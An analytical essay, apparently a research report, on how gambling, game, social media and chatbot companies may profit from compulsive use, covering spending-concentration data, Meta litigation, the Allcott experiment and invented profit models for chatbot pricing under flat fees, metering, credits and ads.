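The review *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* covers other studies that followed people over time. In all five studies of adolescents, early exposure to in-game purchases or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Only two of the four studies of adults found that gaming predicted later gambling. Two studies also tested whether gambling predicted later gaming and found no significant effect.

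The same people may also be prone to both gambling problems and risky loot box use. In *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2*, gambling problems no longer predicted risky loot box use once the analysis included problem gaming and mistaken beliefs about gambling, such as an illusion of control. Gambling problems still predicted how much people spent.

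As with gambling, which way the cause runs matters less for a company's incentive than for judging the harm. If loot boxes lead people into gambling, the company adds to the number of people with a gambling problem, and if they attract people who already have one, it profits from a problem it didn't cause.

### How much games differ

Payment records provide the best evidence against treating all games alike. *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023) analyzed $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players of 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. The researchers sorted the games into four types by how spending was divided among paying players. The last column of the table averages the top 1 percent's spending over the full 624 days.

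| Type of game | Source of revenue | Average spent by the top 1% of payers | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Payers spend similar amounts | $19 | $1 |
| Sub-Pareto | Top 20% supply 62% | $138 | $7 |
| Quasi-Pareto | Top 20% supply nearly 80% | $660 | $32 |
| Hyper-Pareto | Top 1% supply about 38% | $1,700 | $83 |

Just under 12 percent of the games belonged to the most concentrated type, in which the top 1 percent of spenders supplied about the same share of revenue as they do at British online gambling operators. Revenue in the sub-Pareto games was about as concentrated as it is for ordinary consumer brands.

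However, counting games rather than money makes the industry look less concentrated than it is. Games Globally reports that the uniform and sub-Pareto games together took in less than 10 percent of the money, although nearly half of the players bought something in them. The rest went to the two more concentrated types.

Games Globally also points out that high spending doesn't necessarily strain a player's budget. Many adults can afford $83 a month for a hobby, but far fewer could afford what the top 1 percent spent in the most extreme game, an average of $66,285 each, or more than $3,200 a month. The payment records can't show how many of these people were in trouble.

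Top spenders paid the most in social casinos, apps that imitate gambling games, but the amounts varied widely from one casino game to another. The top 1 percent spent an average of $16,679 in one and $49 in another. The study did not test which features cause such differences, but pricing must set some of the limits. Nobody can spend $1,700 in a game that sells only one $5 upgrade, but a game that keeps selling random items puts no limit on spending.

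Gambling operators can attribute their concentrated revenue to the kind of people who gamble. Game companies would find that harder to argue, since games in the same app stores range from almost equal spending among players to extreme concentration. A company at least partly chooses how much it depends on its biggest spenders. For example, a chatbot company that charges everyone the same monthly fee has made a different choice from a companion app that also sells credits and gifts.

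## Do social media companies profit from compulsive use?

Social media companies almost certainly profit from compulsive use. They sell advertisers their users' attention, and an experiment suggests that people would spend about a third less time on social media if they had no trouble stopping. But no public data show how much revenue comes from compulsive use, and compulsive use also leads some people to quit.

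### How time becomes money

Most people pay nothing to use Facebook, Instagram or YouTube, so there are no big spenders like those in gambling and video games. Advertisers pay instead, and what a company earns from one user is

revenue = hours of use × ads per hour × price per ad

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned "substantially all" of its 2024 revenue from ads, according to *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by 29 states. The same business model applies to a chatbot that shows ads, as ChatGPT now does.

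Because ad revenue depends on how many ads a person sees as well as the price of each ad, a person with little money can bring in more than a rich one. Suppose an app shows 60 ads an hour. A student who scrolls for three hours a day sees 5,400 ads in a month, and a surgeon who uses it for fifteen minutes a day sees 450. Even if advertisers pay $10 per thousand ads to reach the surgeon and only $2 to reach the student, the student brings in $10.80 and the surgeon $4.50. A casino can win only as much from the student as the student can find or borrow, but that limit doesn't apply to the app because its revenue comes from advertisers.

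What advertisers will pay still sets a looser limit on revenue from heavy use. If the student has $40 a month to spend, a fourth hour of ads each day probably won't lead the student to buy much more, and advertisers who track their sales will bid less. If the price drops to $1.50 per thousand ads, four hours a day bring in $10.80, the same as three hours at the earlier price.

Meta raised a similar objection in the states' lawsuit. The states' expert, Carl Saba, calculated the advertising profits associated with teenagers who averaged more than half an hour a day on Meta's apps, more than one hour, and so on up to five hours. Meta replied that Saba had not shown that more time means more profit. MLex's *Meta loses bid to block US states’ damages expert* (2026) reports that the judge left that question for trial and later cleared Saba to testify. Meta settled in August 2026 for up to about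 $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, before the trial resolved that question.

Meta has argued that teenagers are not central to its business because minors see fewer ads and have less to spend, according to *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* (Dinzeo, 2026). An expert for the other side cited a study that put one year's revenue from ads seen by under-17s at almost $5 billion for Instagram and over $2 billion for YouTube. Meta pointed out that none of the study's five authors had experience modeling ad revenue.

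In its planning documents, Meta treats teenagers as a long-term investment. In one that Dinzeo describes, an employee estimated that the lack of teens on Facebook would cost the company $150 million in 2019 and $1.8 billion by 2030, when Facebook would have 30 million fewer users than it could have had. The 2030 figure is about $60 per missing user. The employee noted that older users each bring in much more revenue but younger ones stay much longer, and suggested paying $100 to $200 to acquire a new teen. The court's order cites another document, on a strategy of showing teens fewer ads on Instagram's short videos to raise their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth". Under that strategy, Meta would show fewer ads per hour now in return for more hours of use over many years.

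### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults to find out how much social media use people would choose to avoid. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so "social media" here includes some ordinary browsing.

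The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a product today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use a product more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested each with a separate, randomly assigned treatment.

To test for habit formation, researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that habit played a part, because if people had cut back only for the money, their use should have returned to normal at once.

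To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app. Most of these limits could not be lifted immediately. Although the limits were optional, 78 percent of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool, which is hard to explain if they were content with how much they used their phones.

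The 22 minutes measure only the direct effect of self-control problems. Extra use today also strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later. When Allcott and colleagues put both effects into an economic model, they estimated that people without self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes, or 31 percent, less per day.

If ads per hour and the price per ad stayed the same, an app whose users followed that pattern would lose 31 percent of its advertising revenue. The actual loss might be smaller, because advertisers would compete for fewer ads and might pay more for each. The study's estimate could also be too high or too low. The participants were volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the effect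 grew.

### Who supplies the time

The effect varied widely around the 48-minute average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32 percent and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. These figures imply that the most affected third accounted for at least half of the unwanted time.

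Time is still bound to be more evenly spread than gambling losses. The participants used the six apps for an average of about 155 minutes a day. Someone who used them for all 16 waking hours would reach about six times that, so the top 1 percent of such a group could account for at most about 6 percent of the hours, compared with 37 percent of revenue in British online gambling. Time on a single app could be more concentrated, because many of its users may open it for only a few minutes a day.

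Better figures would have to come from the companies, and the ones they have produced are in dispute. In February 2026, a federal judge ordered Meta to redo its data on time spent after the states argued that the company had skewed the times downward, according to *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026). Meta and Google do not publish revenue by how heavily people use their apps. Researchers have calculated the share of gambling revenue that comes from compulsive gamblers, but outsiders cannot do the same for social media without that revenue data and some measure of which users have trouble stopping.

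Heavy use isn't always compulsive, so hours alone would not be enough to show compulsion. In *The Trillion-Dollar Lawsuit Against Meta Doesn’t Compute*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) objects that the states counted teenagers who averaged as little as half an hour a day. Loesel writes that research linking social media to poor mental health generally finds the risk above three hours a day, and that even this is contested. The objection is sound for the half-hour cutoff but applies less to Saba's higher cutoffs.

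### What Meta's researchers found

Meta has tried to measure compulsive use, which its researchers call problematic use, and got very different answers depending on the definition:

- About 3 percent of American Facebook users, in a study that Meta published in 2019, felt a lack of control over their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it, as the Egypt Independent reports.
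- One in eight users, in research that leaked to the press, reported compulsive use that interfered with their sleep, work and relationships, according to The Verge's *Facebook reportedly is aware of the level of ‘problematic use’* (2021).
- In a 2018 internal survey of 20,000 American users, 55 percent had mild and 3.1 percent severe "addiction", according to a summary of court filings by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025).

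Meta's defense of the leaked study is partly convincing. When it published the slides, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Meta added notes explaining that it had deliberately chosen a wide definition, to improve the app for more people, and that the survey relied on self-reports. It also said that a person might use Facebook because they can't sleep, rather than lose sleep because they use Facebook. But even 3 percent of users in the United States would be millions of people.

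Some employees also worried about what their targets encouraged. One wrote that some users were clearly addicted and that the push for more sessions gave Meta a reason to make "our product more addictive", according to the court's order. Another wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to raise engagement. Plaintiffs' lawyers picked these remarks from a very large set of documents, so the remarks prove that some employees held such views but don't prove that Meta's leaders agreed.

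Meta's targets are stronger evidence. Dinzeo reports that a slide deck on the company's strategy for 2017 listed "time spent" as a "top line goal". Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company had since replaced time spent with "utility and value" as its goal, and asked why people would keep using a product for long if it gave them a bad experience.

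Meta's research gives Zuckerberg's argument some support. The court's order quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that called problematic use "a driver of churn", meaning that it leads people to leave. Teens who said Instagram interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete it. That gives Meta a financial reason to reduce compulsive use, though not necessarily a sufficient one. A user who spends three times as long on an app each day as another user, but leaves in half the time, still sees more ads in total.

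Companies tended to protect engagement when they designed their own remedies for compulsive use. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared internal documents from American lawsuits with the companies' public risk reports. They report that TikTok's leaders at first required new screen-time tools to reduce use by no more than 5 percent. The limits that people set for themselves in the experiment cut use by 16 percent, more than TikTok's rule would have allowed. Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teens would not use its optional "take a break" feature. But 78 percent of the experiment's participants kept limits after a survey walked them through the choice, so low take-up doesn't mean that people don't want them.

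Meta also tested what happened when people gave up its apps, in a 2020 project code-named Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to filings described by The Jakarta Post (2025). The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and internally declared the findings tainted.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed and ran Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the lawyers also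 blamed beauty filters and compared the apps to a "digital casino".

The case focused on design because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge therefore told jurors to ignore the content Kaley had seen. Ten of the twelve jurors found that both companies knew or should have known of the danger to minors, failed to warn of it, and were a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment, with Meta to pay 70 percent and Google 30 percent.

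Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies argue that the case is an attempt to get around Section 230. Meta also says that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

The verdict provides little evidence of how much either company earns from compulsive use. The jury had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in harm to one person, who also had a troubled home life. It didn't have to find that the apps were the only cause or that most heavy users suffer. YouTube's data showed that Kaley averaged about one minute a day on its endlessly scrolling short videos.

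The punitive award is more relevant to incentives because it required a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. In upholding it, Kuhl found "substantial evidence" that YouTube had put profits ahead of minors' safety, according to the plaintiff's lawyers in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). That means jurors could reasonably believe it on the evidence they heard, but it doesn't establish how large the profits were.

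The award alone barely changes the incentive to encourage compulsive use. Meta earns $196.2 billion a year from advertising, according to DesignRush's *Meta's $196.2 Billion Ad Model Goes on Trial Over Child Safety*, so its $4.2 million share of the award equals about eleven minutes of ad revenue. The thousands of similar claims still pending pose a larger financial threat, although one jury's verdict doesn't bind the courts that will hear them.

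### Is it addiction?

Meta's executives accept that some people use its apps too much but reject the word "addiction". Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, lists social media addiction as a disorder. Kaley's therapist never diagnosed her with social media addiction, but believed that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. But the psychiatrist Anna Lembke, an expert for the plaintiffs, defines addiction as continued, compulsive use despite harm, a definition that doesn't require a drug (*Expert Report of Anna Lembke*, 2025).

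The judge in the states' case held that the diagnostic manuals don't settle the matter, partly because the DSM-5 dates from 2013 and much of the research is newer. A diagnosis matters even less to a company's incentives, because an app earns the same from an hour of use that someone tried and failed to avoid, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it a disorder.

There is also evidence that many people benefit from social media. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* notes that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it, though non-users may differ in other ways, such as having fewer friends to talk to. In a Meta survey reported in The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, a fifth of teens said they felt worse after using its apps, but 41 percent felt positive.

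The experiment is consistent with this, as the group paid to cut back reported only slightly better well-being. The improvement came mostly from better concentration, and their happiness and depression did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

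So people may be glad to have spent most of the time that these companies sell. But as Allcott and colleagues point out, features people enjoy and features they can't resist both raise time spent. A company that judges new designs by time spent will keep both kinds.

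## When does an extra hour of chatbot use raise profit?

An extra hour of chatbot use raises profit when it brings in more revenue than the computing costs. It can bring in revenue directly through ads, credits or per-token charges. Under a flat monthly fee, the user pays the same either way, so an extra hour raises profit only if it makes the user more likely to renew.

Showing someone another hour of posts costs a social media company very little, but a chatbot company has to pay for the computing behind every answer. Character.AI, for example, is an app where people talk to invented characters. Every extra chat adds to the company's computing bill, while its main paid plan stays at $9.99 a month, according to Sacra's investor note *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*.

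### A model of profit from one user

A company's monthly profit from one user is

profit = F + (p + a − c) × h

Here F is the monthly fee and h is the hours of use. The other letters are hourly amounts, where p is metered charges, a is ad revenue (ads per hour times the price per ad, as with social media), and c is the serving cost (the company's spending on computing to answer the user). Many products have only one source of revenue, so the other revenue terms are zero.

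Subscribers also decide every month whether to stay. If a share r of subscribers renews each month, 100 new subscribers become 100r in the second month and 100r² in the third. The sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r), which is the average number of months a subscriber stays. Lifetime profit per subscriber is therefore monthly profit divided by (1 − r). This formula assumes a constant renewal rate and leaves out interest, app store commissions and the cost of attracting the subscriber.

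In this invented example, two subscribers each pay a flat $20 a month for a plan without ads. The light user spends 20 hours a month with the chatbot, about 40 minutes a day, and has a 90 percent chance of renewing each month, so stays 10 months on average. The heavy user spends 60 hours a month and has a 95 percent chance of renewing, so stays 20 months on average. The table shows each user's lifetime profit.

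| Serving cost per hour | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $196 | $376 |
| $0.10 | $180 | $280 |
| $0.20 | $160 | $160 |
| $0.30 | $140 | $40 |

At 10 cents an hour, the heavy user costs three times as much to serve but is worth $100 more, because the company collects the fee for twice as long. At 20 cents, the two users are worth the same. At 30 cents, the company keeps only $2 a month from the heavy user, or $40 over 20 months, which is less than it earns from the lighter user. So a flat fee gives the company a reason to discourage heavy use only when serving is expensive or heavy use does little to increase renewals.

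The break-even hourly serving cost also depends on the fee, and for these two users it is 1 percent of the monthly price. On a $5 plan, the heavy user would be worth more only if serving cost less than 5 cents an hour. If chatbot companies cut prices to compete, heavy subscribers would become less attractive to them.

The same model gives a test for a single extra hour a month. It raises lifetime profit if

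p + a + (rise in r) × (lifetime profit) > c

With a flat fee and no ads, p and a are zero. If each hour of use costs the company 10 cents, the light user is worth $180, so an extra hour raises profit if it increases the renewal rate by more than 0.10/180, or about 0.06 percentage points. In the example, 40 more hours come with a renewal rate 5 points higher, or about 0.13 points per hour, which is more than twice the break-even increase.

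### Does heavy use keep people subscribed?

That comparison attributes the higher renewal rate to the extra hours, but they may not be the cause. A programmer who needs a chatbot for work will use it a lot and keep paying for it. Suppose the heavy user would renew at 95 percent even after cutting back to 20 hours. At 10 cents an hour, this user would then be worth $360 instead of $280. The company would be losing $80 on the extra hours, even though heavy users would appear in its records as its most valuable subscribers.

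The extra hours could also cause only part of the 5-point gap in renewal rates. If the company got the light user to spend 60 hours a month, its profit would rise only if the renewal rate rose from 90 percent to at least 92.2 percent, so the hours would have to cause at least a little under half of the gap. A company can measure this by giving a random half of its users a feature that raises use and comparing renewals a few months later, but outsiders can't run that experiment.

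OpenAI's chief financial officer connects habit with profit. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes that as AI systems become a habit, "usage becomes deeper and more persistent", and that the resulting predictability strengthens the company's economics. Friar makes this claim in general terms and gives no renewal rates. The claim also covers businesses that have built OpenAI's models into their work, so it isn't evidence that the company wants people to use ChatGPT compulsively.

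Heavy use can also drive people away, as Meta found with teenagers who said that Instagram interfered with their lives. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of how people get hooked on short videos and tire of them. The paper mainly aims to reduce addiction, but it notes that companies could use the same mechanisms for growth, by scheduling content to keep users long term without burning them out. Such a company would have a reason to limit use only when users were close to quitting, and they may be worse off long before then.

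Some flat-fee businesses profit from customers who rarely show up. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. In a survey, members predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual attendance was 4.17. Among members who quit, an average of 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their membership.

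In the chatbot example, a subscriber who never opens the app and renews at 90 percent is worth $200 at any serving cost, more than the light user. If people canceled a $20 chatbot plan as slowly as they canceled gym memberships, each would pay about $46 after losing interest. But when serving costs 2 cents an hour, an idle subscriber who renews at 90 percent is worth less than the heavy user, and would have to renew at almost 95 percent to be worth as much.

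DellaVigna and Malmendier favor the explanation that people are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings. People overestimate how much they will exercise because exercise takes effort now and benefits them later. With chatbots, overconfidence may instead lead people to underestimate their compulsive use, which is pleasant now and harmful later. They might then choose to pay as they go, expecting to spend little, and end up paying more than a subscription would have cost.

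### Falling serving costs

A company selling the same $20 plan can have reason to discourage heavy use one year and encourage it the next, because AI gets cheaper so quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

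If the serving cost in the example started at 30 cents an hour and fell at that rate, it would drop below the 20-cent break-even point within two months and reach 2.3 cents after a year. The light user's value would rise from $140 to $195, and the heavy user's from $40 to $372.

Actual serving costs probably fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. They also suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, so part of the fall in price may come from a shrinking markup rather than cheaper computing. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance first appears to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gave an earlier estimate of about 5- to 10-fold a year and warned that the pace might slow, because a model can probably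 get only so small before it loses the ability in question.

A bigger complication is that companies keep replacing their models with ones that need more computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any given level of performance got cheaper. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged twice as much per token (a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes) as for its previous top model, Opus 4.8. GeekPark's *Why AI subscriptions are bound to die out* (2026) reports that one developer on a $100-a-month Anthropic plan used tokens with a list price of almost $100 in a single session with a coding agent, a program that works through a task on its own. Anthropic's own cost may have been much lower.

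Total spending has risen too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the increase came from adding customers and training new models, so it doesn't show that an hour of use costs more.

The effect on incentives will probably differ by type of use. A programmer wants the newest model and may run several agents at once. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening about their day may be content with the quality of a two-year-old model. The cost of providing that quality is still falling 4.7-fold a year, which would take 30 cents an hour down to about 6 cents in a year. Sacra reports that Character.AI halved its cost per token in January 2026, and that Chai, a rival companion app, limits costs by using its own smaller models. Companies that charge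 flat fees will therefore probably start to gain from long conversations before they gain from long coding sessions. Adding voice or video could delay this by making each hour more expensive again.

### How the charge changes the incentive

Serving costs matter less when use brings in revenue directly. The table compares the profit from one more hour of use under four ways of charging, leaving out any effect on renewals. The prices are again invented.

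| Way of charging | Profit if serving costs $0.10 an hour | Profit if serving costs $0.02 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | −$0.10 | −$0.02 |
| Metered tokens, at twice the serving cost | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Credits, at $0.50 an hour | $0.40 | $0.48 |
| Six ads an hour, at $10 per thousand | −$0.04 | $0.04 |

### Caps and higher tiers

On a flat plan without a cap, a $20 subscriber who costs 30 cents an hour loses the company money after 67 hours in a month. A cap limits that loss. Owen (2026), in *What AI usage brakes mean for your SaaS plan*, relays a pricing consultant's advice to introduce limits gradually, starting with the heaviest 0.01 percent of users. By the time the limits affect about 4 percent of users, the consultant says, a company may have solved 60 to 80 percent of its cost problem. These are one consultant's rough figures, but a company that follows the advice is trying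 to reduce use by its heaviest users.

An extra hour of use can also raise profit if the company sells a bigger plan. Suppose the $20 plan stops at 60 hours a month and a $100 plan allows 200. If each hour costs 10 cents to serve, a subscriber who reaches the first cap brings in a profit of $14 a month, and one who upgrades and uses all 200 hours brings in $80. An extra hour that raises the chance of an upgrade by just one percentage point is then worth an expected 66 cents a month, several times what it costs to serve. The most valuable hours on the $20 plan are the ones that bring a user up to the cap. This also depends on serving costs, since at 60 cents an hour, a subscriber who used all 200 hours would pay $100 a month and cost the company $120.

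Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue* says that the AI search company Perplexity has pushed heavy users from flat plans toward more expensive tiers and extra credits. But pushing too hard may make users less likely to renew. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), which collected posts from users of coding tools, found that they talked most about canceling when their plan's allowance was a sum of money that expensive models used up quickly. One subscriber to a $200 plan complained that a single small task had used about 21 percent of the month's quota. Angry customers are the most likely to post, so these posts are weak evidence of how many people cancel.

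A cap forces a break for someone who has trouble stopping, much like the time limits in the social media experiment. But a chatbot company with a higher tier also sells a way past its cap, and the user sees the offer when they most want to continue.

### Metered tokens

With metered pricing, an extra hour is profitable whenever the charge exceeds the serving cost. The extra hour also raises the customer's bill, which gives the customer a reason to stop. A software firm can compare the bill with the value of the work and switch to a cheaper model if the bill is higher.

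Falling costs don't necessarily make metered use more profitable, because competitors can cut their token prices as well. In the table, profit per hour falls from 10 cents to 2 cents as serving gets cheaper. On a flat plan, the company keeps the savings until a rival offers a lower fee.

Several companies moved toward metering in the spring of 2026. GeekPark reports that in April OpenAI began charging for its coding tool Codex by the token instead of by the message, and that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot switched to credits by June 1 and included $10 of credits in its $10 plan. Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowances for outside agent software such as OpenClaw. It also announced that Fable 5 would leave its subscription plans after two weeks and that subscribers would then have to buy usage credits. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from December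 1 for new Copilot Business licenses sold through its partners, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026).

GeekPark concludes that flat subscriptions for AI are doomed, but its examples mostly concern coding and agents, which use far more computing than conversation does. If charging by usage stays limited to those areas, companies will earn more from an extra hour of professional use, while an extra hour of ordinary conversation will still affect profit mainly through whether users renew.

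Under metering, revenue also depends more on tokens than on time. A longer answer, or an agent that takes more steps than it needs, adds to the bill even if the customer spends no more time with the product. That can give the provider a reason to waste customers' money, but this is a different problem from compulsive use.

### Companion-app credits

Companion apps are chatbot products that people use mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Credits in these apps resemble purchases in a free-to-play game. The company can set the price of a credit without regard to computing costs. If a user spends credits on a virtual gift for a character, the gift may be only a stored picture, so nearly the whole price is profit.

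Suppose an app charges $10 a month, sells a $5 pack of credits for every ten hours of use and pays 2 cents an hour for computing. Someone who uses it for 20 hours a month brings in a profit of $19.60, and someone who uses it for 60 hours brings in $38.80. Without the credits, the 60-hour user would be less profitable than the 20-hour user ($8.80 compared with $9.60). With the credits, longer use raises profit immediately, even if it has no effect on renewals.

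Sacra, which advises investors, writes that Character.AI must turn engagement into more expensive subscriptions, virtual goods or other formats "that earn more per heavy user", while also cutting its computing costs. The advice is understandable, since Sacra estimates the company's yearly revenue at about $30 million and its traffic at more than a billion queries a day, which comes to less than a hundredth of a cent per query. But the recommendation comes from an outside firm and doesn't show what Character.AI decided.

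Charging by the hour limits a lonely person's use less reliably than a software firm's. The firm can compare the bill with the work it got done. Someone who pays to keep talking to a companion chatbot has no similar way to judge whether the bill is worth it, and if their use is compulsive, they may keep paying even after they want to stop. Like a gambler, they are then limited only by what they can afford or borrow.

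### Advertising

Six ads an hour at $10 per thousand ads bring in 6 cents. At that rate, an extra hour of use loses money if serving it costs 10 cents and makes money if it costs 2 cents. A company could show more ads, but each one may annoy the user. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that intrusive ads provoke negative feelings and reduce engagement with AI products.

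Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model that trade-off and conclude that a company should add an ad to an answer only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without ads, which includes the chance that the user stays or subscribes. They assume that the company can predict those effects. If it can, the people who see the most ads will be those whom ads don't drive away. A person who uses a chatbot compulsively might well be one of them, although the model doesn't cover compulsion.

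Advertising can also remove a company's incentive to cap free use. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) shows theoretically that a company has to widen access to its content to sell users' attention. Once ads cover the cost of serving free users, the company loses revenue by limiting how many messages they can send.

The profit from an extra hour also depends on what the user talks about. In the early test that Sacra describes, OpenAI showed ads only to American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and didn't show ads near sensitive topics. An extra hour spent discussing a mental health crisis, for example, would cost the company money and earn no ad revenue. The rule therefore removes the direct reward for some of the most worrying conversations, but the company may still gain if the user comes back the next day to ask about a topic that can carry ads, such as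 vacations.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) compares advertising with fixed prices. In its model, a person first decides which platforms to join and then how to divide their time among them. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but each further minute on it is harder to resist.

Platforms that charge a fixed price regardless of time spent do not make their service addictive, because that would only lower what people are willing to pay. Competing platforms that are free and earn money from attention always make theirs somewhat addictive. Competition makes matters worse if people have little time to spare, because each platform then tries to take time away from the others. Competition helps if people have plenty of time, because a user can leave a very addictive platform for a rival.

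Even in this model, the user does better with free platforms than with fixed prices if there are at least two platforms and the total amount of time is fixed. Someone who quits one platform can spend that time on another, and the more gripping the alternative is, the more each platform has to offer to keep them.

The result for fixed prices relies on assumptions that fit chatbots badly. It assumes that people know how addictive each platform is before joining and that they join only once, whereas chatbot subscribers find out over time and decide every month whether to stay. By then a habit may make it harder to cancel, so a company charging a flat fee can gain from addictiveness that would have put the same person off at the start. Ichihashi and Kim also leave out serving costs, which would make extra time less profitable under advertising. Their model gives a good reason to expect a weaker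 incentive to make a chatbot addictive under flat fees than under ads, but not to expect flat fees to remove that incentive.

### What habit adds

The analysis so far counts only an hour's effect on that month's revenue and on the renewal rate. An hour of use may also strengthen a habit and so lead to more hours later. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) uses this pattern to define addiction. In its theory, past consumption builds up a stock that makes further consumption more attractive and that wears off over time.

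Cigarettes show how large the carryover can be. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a 10 percent price rise lasting one period cut smoking by 3 percent in that period and 1.5 percent in the next, so half of the effect carried over. A permanent 10 percent rise cut smoking by 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. In the social media experiment, about a third of the reduction in use persisted in the first three weeks after the payments ended.

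If half of any extra chatbot use carried over from each month to the next, one extra hour now would lead to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two hours in total. If a third carried over, the total would be one and a half hours. A companion app that earns 48 cents on every extra hour would gain 96 cents in the first case and 72 cents in the second. A company that loses 10 cents on every hour would lose 20 or 15 cents. Habit multiplies the direct gain or loss without changing its sign, though on a flat plan it may also raise renewals enough to make an unprofitable hour profitable.

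Becker and Murphy also predict that few people will remain light users of a strongly addictive product. People whose past use is below a certain level drift back toward zero, while those above it use more and more until they settle at a high level. If chatbots worked like this, a company that profits from use would have a reason to be generous at first, to get people past that point. Anthropic's two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge would fit this prediction, but it could also be an ordinary free trial, or an offer from a company that wants to give everyone its best model and can't afford to for long.

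The theory assumes that people have stable preferences and consider the future effects of their habits, although they may care very little about the future. On this view, an addict's choices are the best ones by the addict's own standards. There is some evidence that smokers look ahead. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) found that earlier support for the theory was fragile, but in their own test, smoking fell after governments announced a tax increase and before it took effect.

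People can anticipate their future behavior without being able to control it. Most participants in the social media experiment kept limits on their own later choices when offered them, whereas a person of the kind Becker and Murphy describe would never pay for a tool that imposes such limits.

### Gains that don't come from the user's bill

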